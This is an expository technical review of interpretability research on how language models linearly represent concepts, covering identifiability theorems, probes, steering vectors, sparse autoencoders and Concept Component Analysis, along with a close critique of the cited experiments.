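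The definition also gives a way to steer the model. Adding v to f(s) changes the log-odds of the answer to a query by w·v, where w is the probe for that query. To change the log-odds for one query without changing the others, v must have a non-zero inner product with that query's probe and a zero inner product with the rest. Such a v exists unless that query's probe is a linear combination of the others.

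If two models make equal predictions and satisfy the diversity condition, an invertible matrix M relates their embeddings by f(x) = M f′(x). Substituting this into the definition gives

f′(sq) = M⁻¹HM f′(s) + M⁻¹t,

so if one model linearly represents the query, the other does too, with a different matrix and vector. This is the "all or none" theorem in its simplest form. Marconato and colleagues extend it to models that fail the diversity condition, provided that the relation involves only the parts of the embedding and unembedding spaces that affect the predictions. Under the same conditions, either all equivalent models or none have the linear subspace and the linear probe that the relation implies.

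Parallel differences between unembeddings also correspond to a property of the predictions. The difference between "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to that between "lucky" and "luckiest" exactly when, after every text, the log-odds between the first two words are the same multiple of the log-odds between the second two. Here too, the differences only need to be parallel in the directions that affect the predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that even pairs of random strings, such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te", could have parallel differences.

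The theorem does not show that any model has these properties, and exact relational linearity is a strong requirement. Consider an English text and a French text that both end in "2 + 2 =". If a model gives the same next-token probabilities after both, the diversity condition implies that their final embeddings are equal. If the question about English is then added to each text, the model could still output the correct answer for each, because later positions use stored vectors from earlier layers. But no H and t can map one embedding to two different ones, so for such a model, relational linearity can hold only approximately or for a restricted set of texts.

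### The test on 27 concepts

Liu and colleagues tested their account of directions and probes on real models, using word pairs assembled by Park and colleagues. The dataset has 2,024 pairs covering 27 concepts, although Liu and colleagues describe it as "27 counterfactual pairs". Fourteen of the concepts have 50 pairs each. The rest range from four pairs, for pronouns and their possessives, to 228, for German and Spanish words.

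Some of the pairs do not isolate one concept. Examples are "ant" and "black", for a thing and its colour, and "bad" and "terrible", for a frequent and an infrequent word, though these also differ in intensity. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair of tokens can match several concepts, and that no specific pair corresponds to truthfulness.

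For each of 27 concepts, Liu and colleagues computed a direction from the differences between the paired words' representations. They also trained a logistic regression to tell the two sides of the pairs apart and used its weights as the probe. After normalising both sets of vectors, they multiplied the matrix of directions by the matrix of probes. The product was close to the identity matrix for Llama-2 and Pythia models, and for Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1 models in a further test. They regard this as confirmation of their theory, which they take to predict entries near 1 for a direction and probe of the same concept and smaller entries elsewhere.

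If every vector is normalised to length 1, each entry is the cosine of the angle between a direction and a probe. The theory does not predict entries of 1 in this case. In the earlier example, the cosine between the number vector (1, 1) and the probe (1, 0) is 0.71, even though the formula holds exactly. The angle can also differ between models that make the same predictions.

A product close to the identity could even come from meaningless vectors. Suppose we assign 100 random vectors to 50 made-up pairs in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-2-7B. The vectors are nearly orthogonal, with cosines of about 0.016 in magnitude. If they also have equal length, then by symmetry each has about the same influence on the logistic regression. The probe is then almost parallel to the sum of one side minus the sum of the other, which is also the direction we would compute from these pairs. Repeating this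 for 27 made-up concepts would give values near 1 on the diagonal and near 0 elsewhere.

Using the same pairs twice could inflate the diagonal, so Liu and colleagues also computed each direction from half of the pairs and trained the probe on the other half. With random vectors, the diagonal in this test would be close to zero. The diagonal remained high for the real words, but not when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels. The result held for different random splits in Pythia and Llama-2 models. Eight new contrasts, including "good" against "bad" and "authentic" against "fake", showed a similar pattern in Pythia models. This is real evidence that a concept shifts the representations of different words in a common direction. The small off-diagonal entries remain weak evidence, since unrelated vectors would also produce them.

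The split test does not show that individual differences are parallel, because averaging removes much of their variation. Suppose each pair's difference is a shared shift plus a random vector twice as long. Two individual differences then have a cosine of 0.2, but two averages, each over 25 pairs, have a cosine of 0.86. If the probe is close to the difference between the averages, the diagonal entry will be about as high. The test also does not distinguish log-posteriors from any other quantity that shifts when the word changes.

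Jiang and colleagues compared directions from whole sentences with directions from words. For each of four language pairs, they took 150 samples of translated sentences and averaged the differences between their embeddings in Llama-2-7B. The resulting directions were closer to the unembedding directions of matching concepts, such as French and Spanish words, than to those of unrelated concepts, but the cosine similarities were much lower than the averages of 0.97 to 0.99 in their simulations.

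### Different steering vectors with similar effects

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, ask whether the effects of steering determine the vector that produced them. They consider a vector v that a researcher adds, with strength α, to the hidden vector h at some layer. For small α, the change in the output scores is approximately

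α J(x) v,

where the Jacobian J(x) contains the rate at which each token's score changes with each coordinate of h. If J(x)v₀ = 0 for some non-zero v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect to this approximation. So do v + 2v₀, v + 3v₀ and infinitely many others. This is the paper's main theorem.

The algebra is correct, but the theorem needs a v₀ that satisfies the equation for every prompt. The paper's listed assumptions do not guarantee one, since they require only that J(x) have rank at least 1. Venkatesh and Kurapath cite evidence that the effective rank is often below the model's width. But effective rank ignores small singular values, so this evidence does not show that any direction has exactly zero effect.

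Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of ineffective directions from the hidden vectors of 200 prompts. The vectors varied appreciably along only 57 to 63 directions in Llama-3.1-8B, where they have 4,096 coordinates, and along 116 to 139 in Qwen2.5-3B, where they have 2,048. However, 200 vectors can vary in at most 199 directions, so this method would find a large "null space" in any model of this width. It also measures where the hidden vectors vary, not which changes affect the output. If the output is h₁ + 5h₂ and h₂ is zero for every prompt, the method classes h₂ as ineffective, although steering along it would have a large effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions without appreciable variation are the same as those that don't affect the output.

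Their main experiments steered the instruction-tuned versions of both models at the middle layer. They studied formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, and computed a steering vector for each trait by averaging the differences within 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. Separate classifiers then scored the generated text for each trait. They compared two steering vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the mean scores divided by their standard deviation, and treated absolute values below 0.2 as negligible.

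| Experiment | Size of Cohen's d |
|---|---|
| Adding random orthogonal directions, 10 seeds | 0.06 to 0.19 across traits and models |
| 50 separate orthogonal directions | 0.08 to 0.29 on average |
| Steering vector from pairs against one from principal components | 0.005 to 0.25 |
| In-distribution, topic-shifted and genre-shifted prompts | Up to about 0.7 |

In the first experiment, each added direction was a random vector of length 1, orthogonal to v. The average effect was about 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen over 100 test prompts. Two independent sets of 100 scores from the same distribution would differ by about 0.11 on average, so these results are close to those expected if the added directions had no effect on the trait. But the perturbation is small if v is much longer than 1. It turns a v of length 10 by less than 6 degrees.

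The curves for v and the perturbed vector also stayed close as the researchers raised the steering strength from 0 to 3. When they tested 50 orthogonal directions separately, three of the ten averages (sentiment in both models and politeness in Llama) exceeded the threshold of 0.2.

The most striking result came from the comparison with principal components. The two steering vectors for sentiment in Llama had a cosine of −0.54, yet their scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This is hard to interpret without knowing how much each vector changed the scores compared with no steering. A principal component has no natural sign, so a researcher could equally well use its negative, which would reverse the effect in the linear approximation. Both signs could therefore match the other vector's effect only if all the effects were small.

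With varied prompts, the effects for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7 on prompts similar to those used to build the vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to greater variance in the classifiers' scores for these traits. But Cohen's d divides by the standard deviation, so more noise would normally make it smaller. These cases look more like exceptions to the equivalence than confirmations of it.

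The changes in individual tokens' output scores are also hard to reconcile with a true null space. Venkatesh and Kurapath added a vector orthogonal to v and of the same length. This moved the scores 85% to 105% as much as steering with v did in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as much in Llama. A vector in the null space would not move them at all. Part of the movement could be a shift common to all tokens, which would not change the softmax output, but the experiment does not measure that shift separately.

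Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, between adding the orthogonal direction to v and replacing v with a random vector of the same length. Adding moved the scores 0.67 to 0.73 times as much as replacing in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as much in Llama. Geometry explains most of this difference, because replacing v removes its effect as well as adding a new one. If the two effects are equally large and at right angles, the expected ratio is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is almost exactly the typical value in Qwen.

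The experiments support a narrower claim than the theorem. Many different vectors have similar effects on a classifier's score for one trait, even though they change the model's token scores in different ways. This still undermines the inference that a vector that makes the text more formal is how the model represents formality.

### Why varied prompts may not single out a direction

A score for one trait leaves most of a steering vector undetermined, even at the last layer. In the four-token source with independent errors, adding (4.39, 0, 4.39) to the log-odds changes an English singular context into an English plural one. Adding (4.39, 4.39, 8.79) changes it into a French plural one. The score from the probe for grammatical number, which has weights (1, −1, 1), rises by 8.79 in both cases, so a researcher who measured only number would consider the two steps equivalent. Varying the prompts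 would not help, because each step changes this score by the same amount in every context.

The full set of log-odds determines a steering vector v at the last layer. Adding v to the embedding changes the log-odds by Dᵀv for every prompt. If D is invertible, the changes on a single prompt are enough to calculate v. The proof about two models with equal predictions uses the same step to recover embeddings from log-odds.

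For a vector added at a middle layer, the change in the log-odds is approximately

Dᵀ G(x) v,

where G(x) describes how the final embedding responds to small changes in the hidden vector. The diversity condition makes D invertible but puts no constraint on G(x). The final embeddings can therefore span every dimension while the later layers still ignore some direction in the middle of the network.

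Varied prompts reveal more of v only if the later layers discard different directions for different prompts. Suppose the hidden vector has three coordinates, and the output depends only on the first after one prompt and only on the second after another. Each prompt then determines one coordinate of v, and together they determine the first two. If the next layer multiplies the third coordinate by zero, no prompt can reveal it.

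Both kinds of direction can occur in a transformer. Llama and Qwen rescale the vector before the output layer, so a small change in its length has almost no effect on the predictions. The corresponding direction at an earlier layer generally varies from prompt to prompt, so a varied set of prompts can rule it out. Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that the weights also create ignored directions that all prompts share. More prompts would not help rule those out, but their experiments do not measure G(x), so they do not establish how many such directions exist.

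They suggest that constraints such as independence, sparsity or invariance across environments might identify a direction that its effects do not identify, but they did not test any of these constraints.

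## Separating individual concepts from a linear mixture

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that the researcher has already chosen. Finding concepts without labels is harder, because knowing the embeddings up to a linear map does not tell us which coordinates deserve a name. Suppose that two quantities, s1 and s2, determine an embedding:

f = s1 (1, 1) + s2 (0, 2).

We can write the same embedding as

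f = (s1 + s2)(1, 1) + s2 (−1, 1),

so the blend s1 + s2 is as good a coordinate as s1. Every invertible 2 by 2 matrix supplies another pair. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien call two models linearly equivalent if an invertible matrix and a constant shift relate their latents, and equivalent up to permutation if the matrix only reorders and rescales them. A researcher who wants to call one coordinate "language" needs the stricter relation.

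### How sparsity can fix the coordinates

The ambiguity shrinks if most texts involve only a few of the quantities. Let s1 be the amount of legal content in a text and s2 the amount of sport:

| Text | s1, s2 | Embedding | s1 + s2, s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short contract | 1, 0 | (1, 1) | 1, 0 |
| Long contract | 3, 0 | (3, 3) | 3, 0 |
| Short match report | 0, 1 | (0, 2) | 1, 1 |
| Long match report | 0, 2 | (0, 4) | 2, 2 |

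Describing these texts takes four non-zero numbers in the original coordinates and six in the blended ones. The embeddings lie on two lines through the origin, and only axes along those lines describe every text with a single non-zero number. We can still swap the axes or change their units, but not mix them. If every text contained varying amounts of both law and sport, the points would fill the plane and no choice of axes would give a sparser description than another.

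The linear map between two models with equal predictions also preserves exact sparse descriptions. If M converts one model's embeddings to the other's, s1(1, 1) + s2(0, 2) becomes s1 M(1, 1) + s2 M(0, 2), with the same amounts s1 and s2. The map can, however, change the angles between embeddings.

Language models may represent more concepts than they have dimensions, an idea known as the superposition hypothesis. If they do, the amount of each concept in an embedding can be ambiguous even if we know every direction. For example, if we add a third direction, (1, −1), to the two above, the embedding (1, 3) equals both (1, 1) + (0, 2) and (1, −1) + 2 (0, 2), and both descriptions use two directions. Dictionary learning, the study of sparse descriptions like these, gives a condition that rules this out. If every set of 2k directions is linearly independent, no embedding has two different descriptions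 with at most k active directions each, because subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most 2k directions. The three directions in our example lie in a plane, so they meet this condition only for k = 1.

One way to guarantee a unique description is *incoherence*, which means that all the directions are nearly at right angles to each other. If no two directions have a cosine larger than μ in magnitude, a description with k active directions is unique when (2k − 1)μ < 1. The smallest Pythia model has 512 dimensions, too few for 32,768 directions to keep every cosine below 0.044 in magnitude. For a dictionary of that size, the guarantee therefore covers at most 11 active directions per text. Descriptions with more active directions may still be unique, but incoherence does not guarantee it.

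These conditions assume that we know the directions. To learn them, we need texts in which each direction appears in enough different combinations with the others. Liu, Gao and colleagues cite dictionary learning in support of their method, but acknowledge that it is unclear whether the mixing matrix A meets dictionary learning's sparsity or incoherence conditions.

### Sparse changes between texts

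A whole text involves many concepts at once, but two related texts may differ in only a few. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, use this to recover concepts from pairs of texts without labels for what differs. They assume that the embedding is linear in the concepts, f = Ac, where c now lists numerical concept values. With far more concepts than dimensions, nobody could invert A. Subtracting the two embeddings in a pair removes every concept that stayed the same:

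f(x2) − f(x1) = A_V δ.

Here V is the set of concepts that vary within at least one pair, δ lists their changes, and A_V contains the matching columns of A. If V has at most d concepts, these columns can be linearly independent. An autoencoder then compresses each difference with one linear map plus a constant and rebuilds it with another, under a limit on the average number of non-zero changes.

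The proof first shows that perfect reconstruction determines δ up to an invertible matrix if the changes span all the dimensions of V. It then uses the sparsity limit to exclude matrices that mix concepts. This second step also requires that the sizes of the changes vary continuously and that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged include changes to every other concept.

Suppose that a third of the pairs change language and number, a third change number and formality, and a third change language and formality. Each pair then has two non-zero changes. If we replace the language coordinate with the sum of the language and number changes, that coordinate is non-zero in every pair instead of two thirds of them. The average number of non-zero changes per pair rises from 2 to 2⅓, so a limit of 2 on this average excludes the sum, even though no pair changes only one concept. If language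 and number always changed together, the sum would be non-zero exactly as often as language alone, and the limit could not exclude it.

Discrete concepts violate the continuity condition. Suppose two concepts can each change by +1 or −1, with both changing in 60% of pairs and each changing alone in 20%. The true changes have 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 non-zero values on average. Their sum and difference have only 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, because one of the two is zero whenever both concepts change, so the sparsest coordinates are the wrong ones. Using the concepts' log-odds instead of their values would restore continuity, but the log-odds of unchanged concepts would then have to stay exactly the same. They did not in the earlier example, where replacing "dog" with "dogs" also changed the log-odds of French.

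The theorem also sets the limit to the true average number of changes, which a researcher would not know. In training, Joshi and colleagues limit the sum of the absolute changes instead of their number, since a count has no useful gradient. They report that the method recovered concepts from several language models and datasets. Each decoder column also serves as a steering vector for one concept.

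The sparsity argument comes from 2023 work by Lachapelle and colleagues, in which a model learns many tasks that each depend on only a few latent variables. The set of latents that a task depends on plays the same role as the set of concepts that change between texts.

When the changes are not varied enough to separate every concept, some may still separate. For latents that respond to actions, Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien work out which ones remain mixed. Without dependence over time, a true latent does not depend on a given learned latent if some action affects that true latent but not the one the learned latent corresponds to. For example, if one command moves a robot's arm and a lamp, and another moves only the lamp, the method can recover the lamp's position separately, but the learned coordinate for the arm may also contain some of the lamp's position.

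### How sparse autoencoders work

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) apply the same idea to single embeddings. An SAE first computes a long list of features z and then rebuilds the embedding from them:

z = ReLU(W_e f + b_e), f̂ = W_d z + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the squared difference between f and f̂ while keeping most features at zero. Researchers hope each feature then stands for one human concept.

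SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. A top-k SAE keeps the k largest features for each input and sets the rest to zero. A batch-top-k SAE applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can use more features than others. A p-annealing SAE penalises the sum of the features, each raised to a power p, and lowers p during training so that the penalty approaches a count of the active features.

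SAEs are less stable than exact sparse descriptions. Their reconstructions are imperfect, and the squared error they minimize depends on vector lengths. The linear map between two equivalent models can change these lengths, so an SAE may lose different details in two models that make identical predictions.

### Scoring features against probes

Liu and colleagues test whether SAE features correspond to concepts, which reconstruction error does not measure. The test is based on their approximate formula, in which the embedding is linear in the log-posteriors. If a feature represents a single concept, they argue, it should follow that concept's log-posterior. To estimate the posteriors, they train a logistic regression on word pairs for each of the 27 concepts. They then exponentiate the SAE features, correlate them with the regressions' outputs, and assign each concept a different feature to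 make the correlations as high as possible.

They trained four kinds of SAE on final-layer embeddings from three Pythia models, using 200 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 32,768 features, and the top-k and batch-top-k versions used k = 32. These are the average correlations over the 27 concepts:

| SAE | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch-top-k | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
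| Top-k | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| p-annealing | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Structured | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

All the averages are below 0.8. Liu and colleagues treat 1 as perfect recovery, but even a perfect feature would score below 1 on their measure, because it correlates a probability (the exponential of the exact log-posterior) with the regression's output, which is on the log-odds scale. For four words with log-odds of −6, −2, 2 and 6, that correlation is 0.95.

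Exponentiation may lower the correlation much more for ordinary SAE features. Suppose a feature is 0 for three words without a concept and 2, 4 and 8 for three words with it, and the regression outputs −3 for the first group and 3 for the second. The feature separates the two groups perfectly both before and after exponentiation, but the correlation falls from 0.80 to 0.46 because e⁸ is much larger than the other values.

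By contrast, choosing the best of 32,768 features raises the scores. The concept of pronouns and their possessives has only four word pairs, or eight words. Among 32,768 independent, normally distributed random features, the best match to any eight numbers would typically have a correlation of about 0.97. The four SAEs scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on this concept for Pythia-1.4B, so these high scores are no evidence that the SAEs recovered the concept. For the 25 pairs that contrast small with big, the best random feature would reach about 0.53, and no SAE scored above 0.54 on that model.

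For concepts with 50 pairs, the figure for random features drops to about 0.39, well below most of the scores. These figures are only a rough guide because SAE features are mostly zero and not independent. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain an average of 0.7. A cleaner test would choose the feature using half of the words and score it on the other half. Liu and colleagues instead checked how sensitive the scores were to the quality of the regression. Changing the regularisation hardly affected the correlations, and flipping up to 15% of the labels lowered them slightly.

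### The structured SAE

The fourth design in the table is Liu and colleagues' own. They reasoned that concepts in text depend on one another, so sparsity alone may not separate them. Their structured SAE has two encoders, each with a ReLU, and adds their outputs:

z = S + R.

The sparsity penalty from the p-annealing SAE applies to S. The penalty on R is the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the matrix that holds R for a batch of inputs. This penalty encourages the matrix to have low rank, which means the features in R vary together in a few patterns.

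The structured SAE's average correlation was about 0.05 higher than the p-annealing SAE's on the smallest model, Pythia-70M, but only about 0.01 higher on the other two, where the standard deviations across training runs were 0.01 to 0.02. The low-rank penalty may not be responsible for the larger gain. When Liu and colleagues varied the penalty's weight from 0.001 to 1, the average correlation stayed between 0.685 and 0.704. The highest value matches the result for Pythia-70M, so they probably ran the test on that model. If so, the structured SAE scored at least 0.685 even with the penalty almost removed, compared with 0.66 for the p-annealing SAE, and the second encoder might account for most of the difference.

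### Concept Component Analysis

*Concept Component Analysis* replaces the SAE with a method, ConCA, that aims to recover each concept's log-posterior directly. If the embedding is a linear mixture of log-posteriors, the paper argues, undoing the mixture should not need a ReLU. ConCA therefore begins with a linear encoder, normalises the result and decodes it linearly:

ẑ = N(W_e f + b_e), f̂ = W_d ẑ + b_d.

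N is the normalisation step. Liu, Gao and colleagues favour layer normalisation, which rescales the features of each input to have mean 0 and variance 1. They normalise to reduce overfitting, since there are far more features than dimensions.

Sparsity needs different treatment from an SAE, because a log-posterior of zero means that the concept value is certain. Pushing log-posteriors towards zero would push every probability towards 1. ConCA therefore penalises the features after an approximate exponential, which would turn log-posteriors back into probabilities. The training loss is

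‖f̂ − f‖² + α Σ_i q(ẑ_i),

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The exact exponential made training unstable, so the main version uses the softplus function, q(z) = log(1 + e^z). It is close to e^z for very negative z, but grows only linearly when z is large.

The penalty seems less closely tied to the theory than this description suggests. The theorem includes a log-posterior for every value of every concept, and the probabilities of one concept's values always sum to 1. If the features were exact log-posteriors and the penalty used the exact exponential, the sum would equal the number of concepts for every text. The idea that few concepts are active makes sense only if we keep one value of each concept, such as French, and drop the other.

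Without normalisation, training could also evade the penalty. Subtracting a large constant from every feature and adjusting the decoder's bias would leave the reconstruction unchanged while every q(ẑ_i) approached zero. Layer normalisation blocks this by fixing the mean at zero, but it also changes what the penalty does. The softplus function can be written as

log(1 + e^z) = z/2 + log(2 cosh(z/2)).

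If the normalisation has no learned scale or shift, the features of each input sum to zero after normalisation, so the z/2 terms cancel in the total. The remaining term is the same for z and −z. The penalty therefore pulls features towards zero from both sides, much as an ordinary sparsity penalty does, even though ConCA's rationale was to avoid this. A learned shift would make it possible to evade the penalty again.

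The ablation results fit this reading. On Pythia-70M, the correlation stayed at about 0.72 to 0.74 in most configurations while α ranged from 0.1 to 0.00005, so the penalty's strength hardly mattered. Liu, Gao and colleagues also tested the exact exponential, restricting the embeddings to ranges where it was stable. It reached a correlation of 0.70 to 0.71, compared with 0.73 for softplus. They take this as support for softplus, but the theory would favour the exact exponential.

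### From configurations to single concepts

ConCA also depends on writing the log-probability of a configuration as a sum of one term per concept. The sum is exact if the concepts are independent given the context, but near-certainty alone does not justify it. The argument for the sum's accuracy in the paper's appendix covers only the few configurations with high probability, but the mixing matrix multiplies the log-probabilities of all configurations.

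Dependence between concepts adds a component that belongs to no single concept. In the earlier example, the prompt "Chat" has probability 0.49 for English text about conversation, 0.49 for French text about a cat, and 0.01 for each of the other two combinations. A second prompt might give all four combinations a probability of 0.25. Each language and each topic has probability 0.5 under both prompts, so a sum over single concepts would give the two prompts the same embedding. But the log-probabilities of the combinations differ. Relative to their average, they are 1.95 for the two likely combinations and −1.95 for the other two under "Chat", and zero for all four under the second prompt. In the formula for configurations, this pattern has its own direction in the embedding. A method that unmixed the embedding perfectly could therefore find a third component, which measures the dependence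 between language and topic.

The paper tests ConCA in a simulation with five binary concepts, where the truth is known. ConCA's features had an average correlation of 0.81 with the outputs of linear probes, compared with 0.64 for a p-annealing SAE. This is encouraging, since the probes here used data in which exactly one concept changed. But the features were still compared with probe outputs, although the simulation would have allowed a comparison with the true posteriors.

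### ConCA against SAEs

On the 27 concepts, Liu, Gao and colleagues summarise the correlations as roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for ConCA and 0.60 to 0.70 for SAEs. The full results are less clearly divided:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-2.8B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConCA, layer normalisation | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| ConCA, group normalisation | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
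| ConCA, batch normalisation | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| p-annealing SAE | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Group normalisation rescales the features in separate groups, and batch normalisation rescales each feature across many inputs. With batch normalisation, ConCA did about as well as the p-annealing SAE. The other two versions of ConCA scored 0.04 to 0.10 higher than that SAE. The comparison left out the structured SAE, whose score of 0.77 on Pythia-2.8B would have narrowed the gap on that model.

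The standard deviations are mostly below 0.01, but they measure only the variation between training runs, not how much the averages would change with a different set of concepts. Scores vary widely between concepts. For Pythia-1.4B, the p-annealing SAE scored 0.44 on things and their parts and 0.90 on adjectives and their "-ly" forms. Liu, Gao and colleagues partly addressed the dependence on the choice of concepts by building 23 more, mostly with 50 word pairs each, and again found higher correlations for ConCA on the Pythia models. Some of the new pairs, such as "oxygen" and "magic-power" for factual and nonfactual, are poor examples of a single change.

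ConCA may also have an advantage unrelated to concepts. Apart from the normalisation, each of its features is a linear function of the embedding, and so is the probe's output. The evaluation can therefore draw on 32,768 linear readouts of the probe's input vector, whereas an SAE sets most of its features to zero for any given word. The exponentiation also suits ConCA better, because normalisation keeps most of its features small. A baseline of random linear readouts with the same normalisation would show how much of the correlation comes from learning.

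In one of the tests that did not use these word pairs, Liu, Gao and colleagues replaced 10,000 final-layer embeddings in Pythia-70M with each method's reconstructions. ConCA preserved the model's predictions better than SAEs did. This test measures how much information a method keeps, not whether it separates concepts.

They also trained classifiers on the features for 113 yes-or-no tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected in 2025, using between 4 and 128 examples per task. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. ConCA often had a higher AUC, but the differences were not statistically significant.

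ConCA did better than SAEs on nearly all of eight further datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples. The researchers translated the text in some datasets into French, Spanish or German, and in others replaced names with those of cartoon characters or inserted random letters. A classifier that uses all the information in the embedding might also beat one restricted to SAE features, so we would need to compare ConCA with the original embeddings before attributing the gain to better-separated concepts.

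### Different seeds, different features

The sparsity objective does not fully determine which features an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same embeddings and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on a feedforward network inside Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They found the same problem in several layers of three language models and with two datasets. SAEs with a ReLU and a penalty on the sum of the features were more stable than top-k SAEs, even at the same level of sparsity. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up the embedding space, but not a complete list of the features the model uses.

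Disagreement between seeds has two possible causes. The training objective may have many equally good solutions, in which case more data or longer training would not help, or it may have one best solution that training often misses. The 30% figure is consistent with either.

Later work suggests that the first cause is at least partly responsible. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independently trained SAE, across many seeds and several models, layers and dictionary sizes. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the embeddings and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

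Even the unstable features had some shared structure. SAEs trained with different seeds found the same low-dimensional subspaces but divided them into features differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with synthetic data, where training recovered the subspace that held a group of true features but not the features themselves. This would happen to law and sport in the earlier example if every text that contained one also contained the other, in varying proportions. Different SAEs could recover the same plane but different axes within it, so the linear ambiguity would remain inside each such group.

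This makes the 30% figure less damaging for SAEs than it first appears, because the features that matter most to the model's output tend to be reproducible. It suggests comparing subspaces as well as single features. But agreement between seeds shows only statistical identifiability. Two SAEs could consistently find the same blend of concepts because they share a training objective.

ConCA's stability across seeds is also uncertain. Its average correlations hardly varied between training runs, but the evaluation selected the best-matching features separately for each run, so two runs could have the same average with different features.
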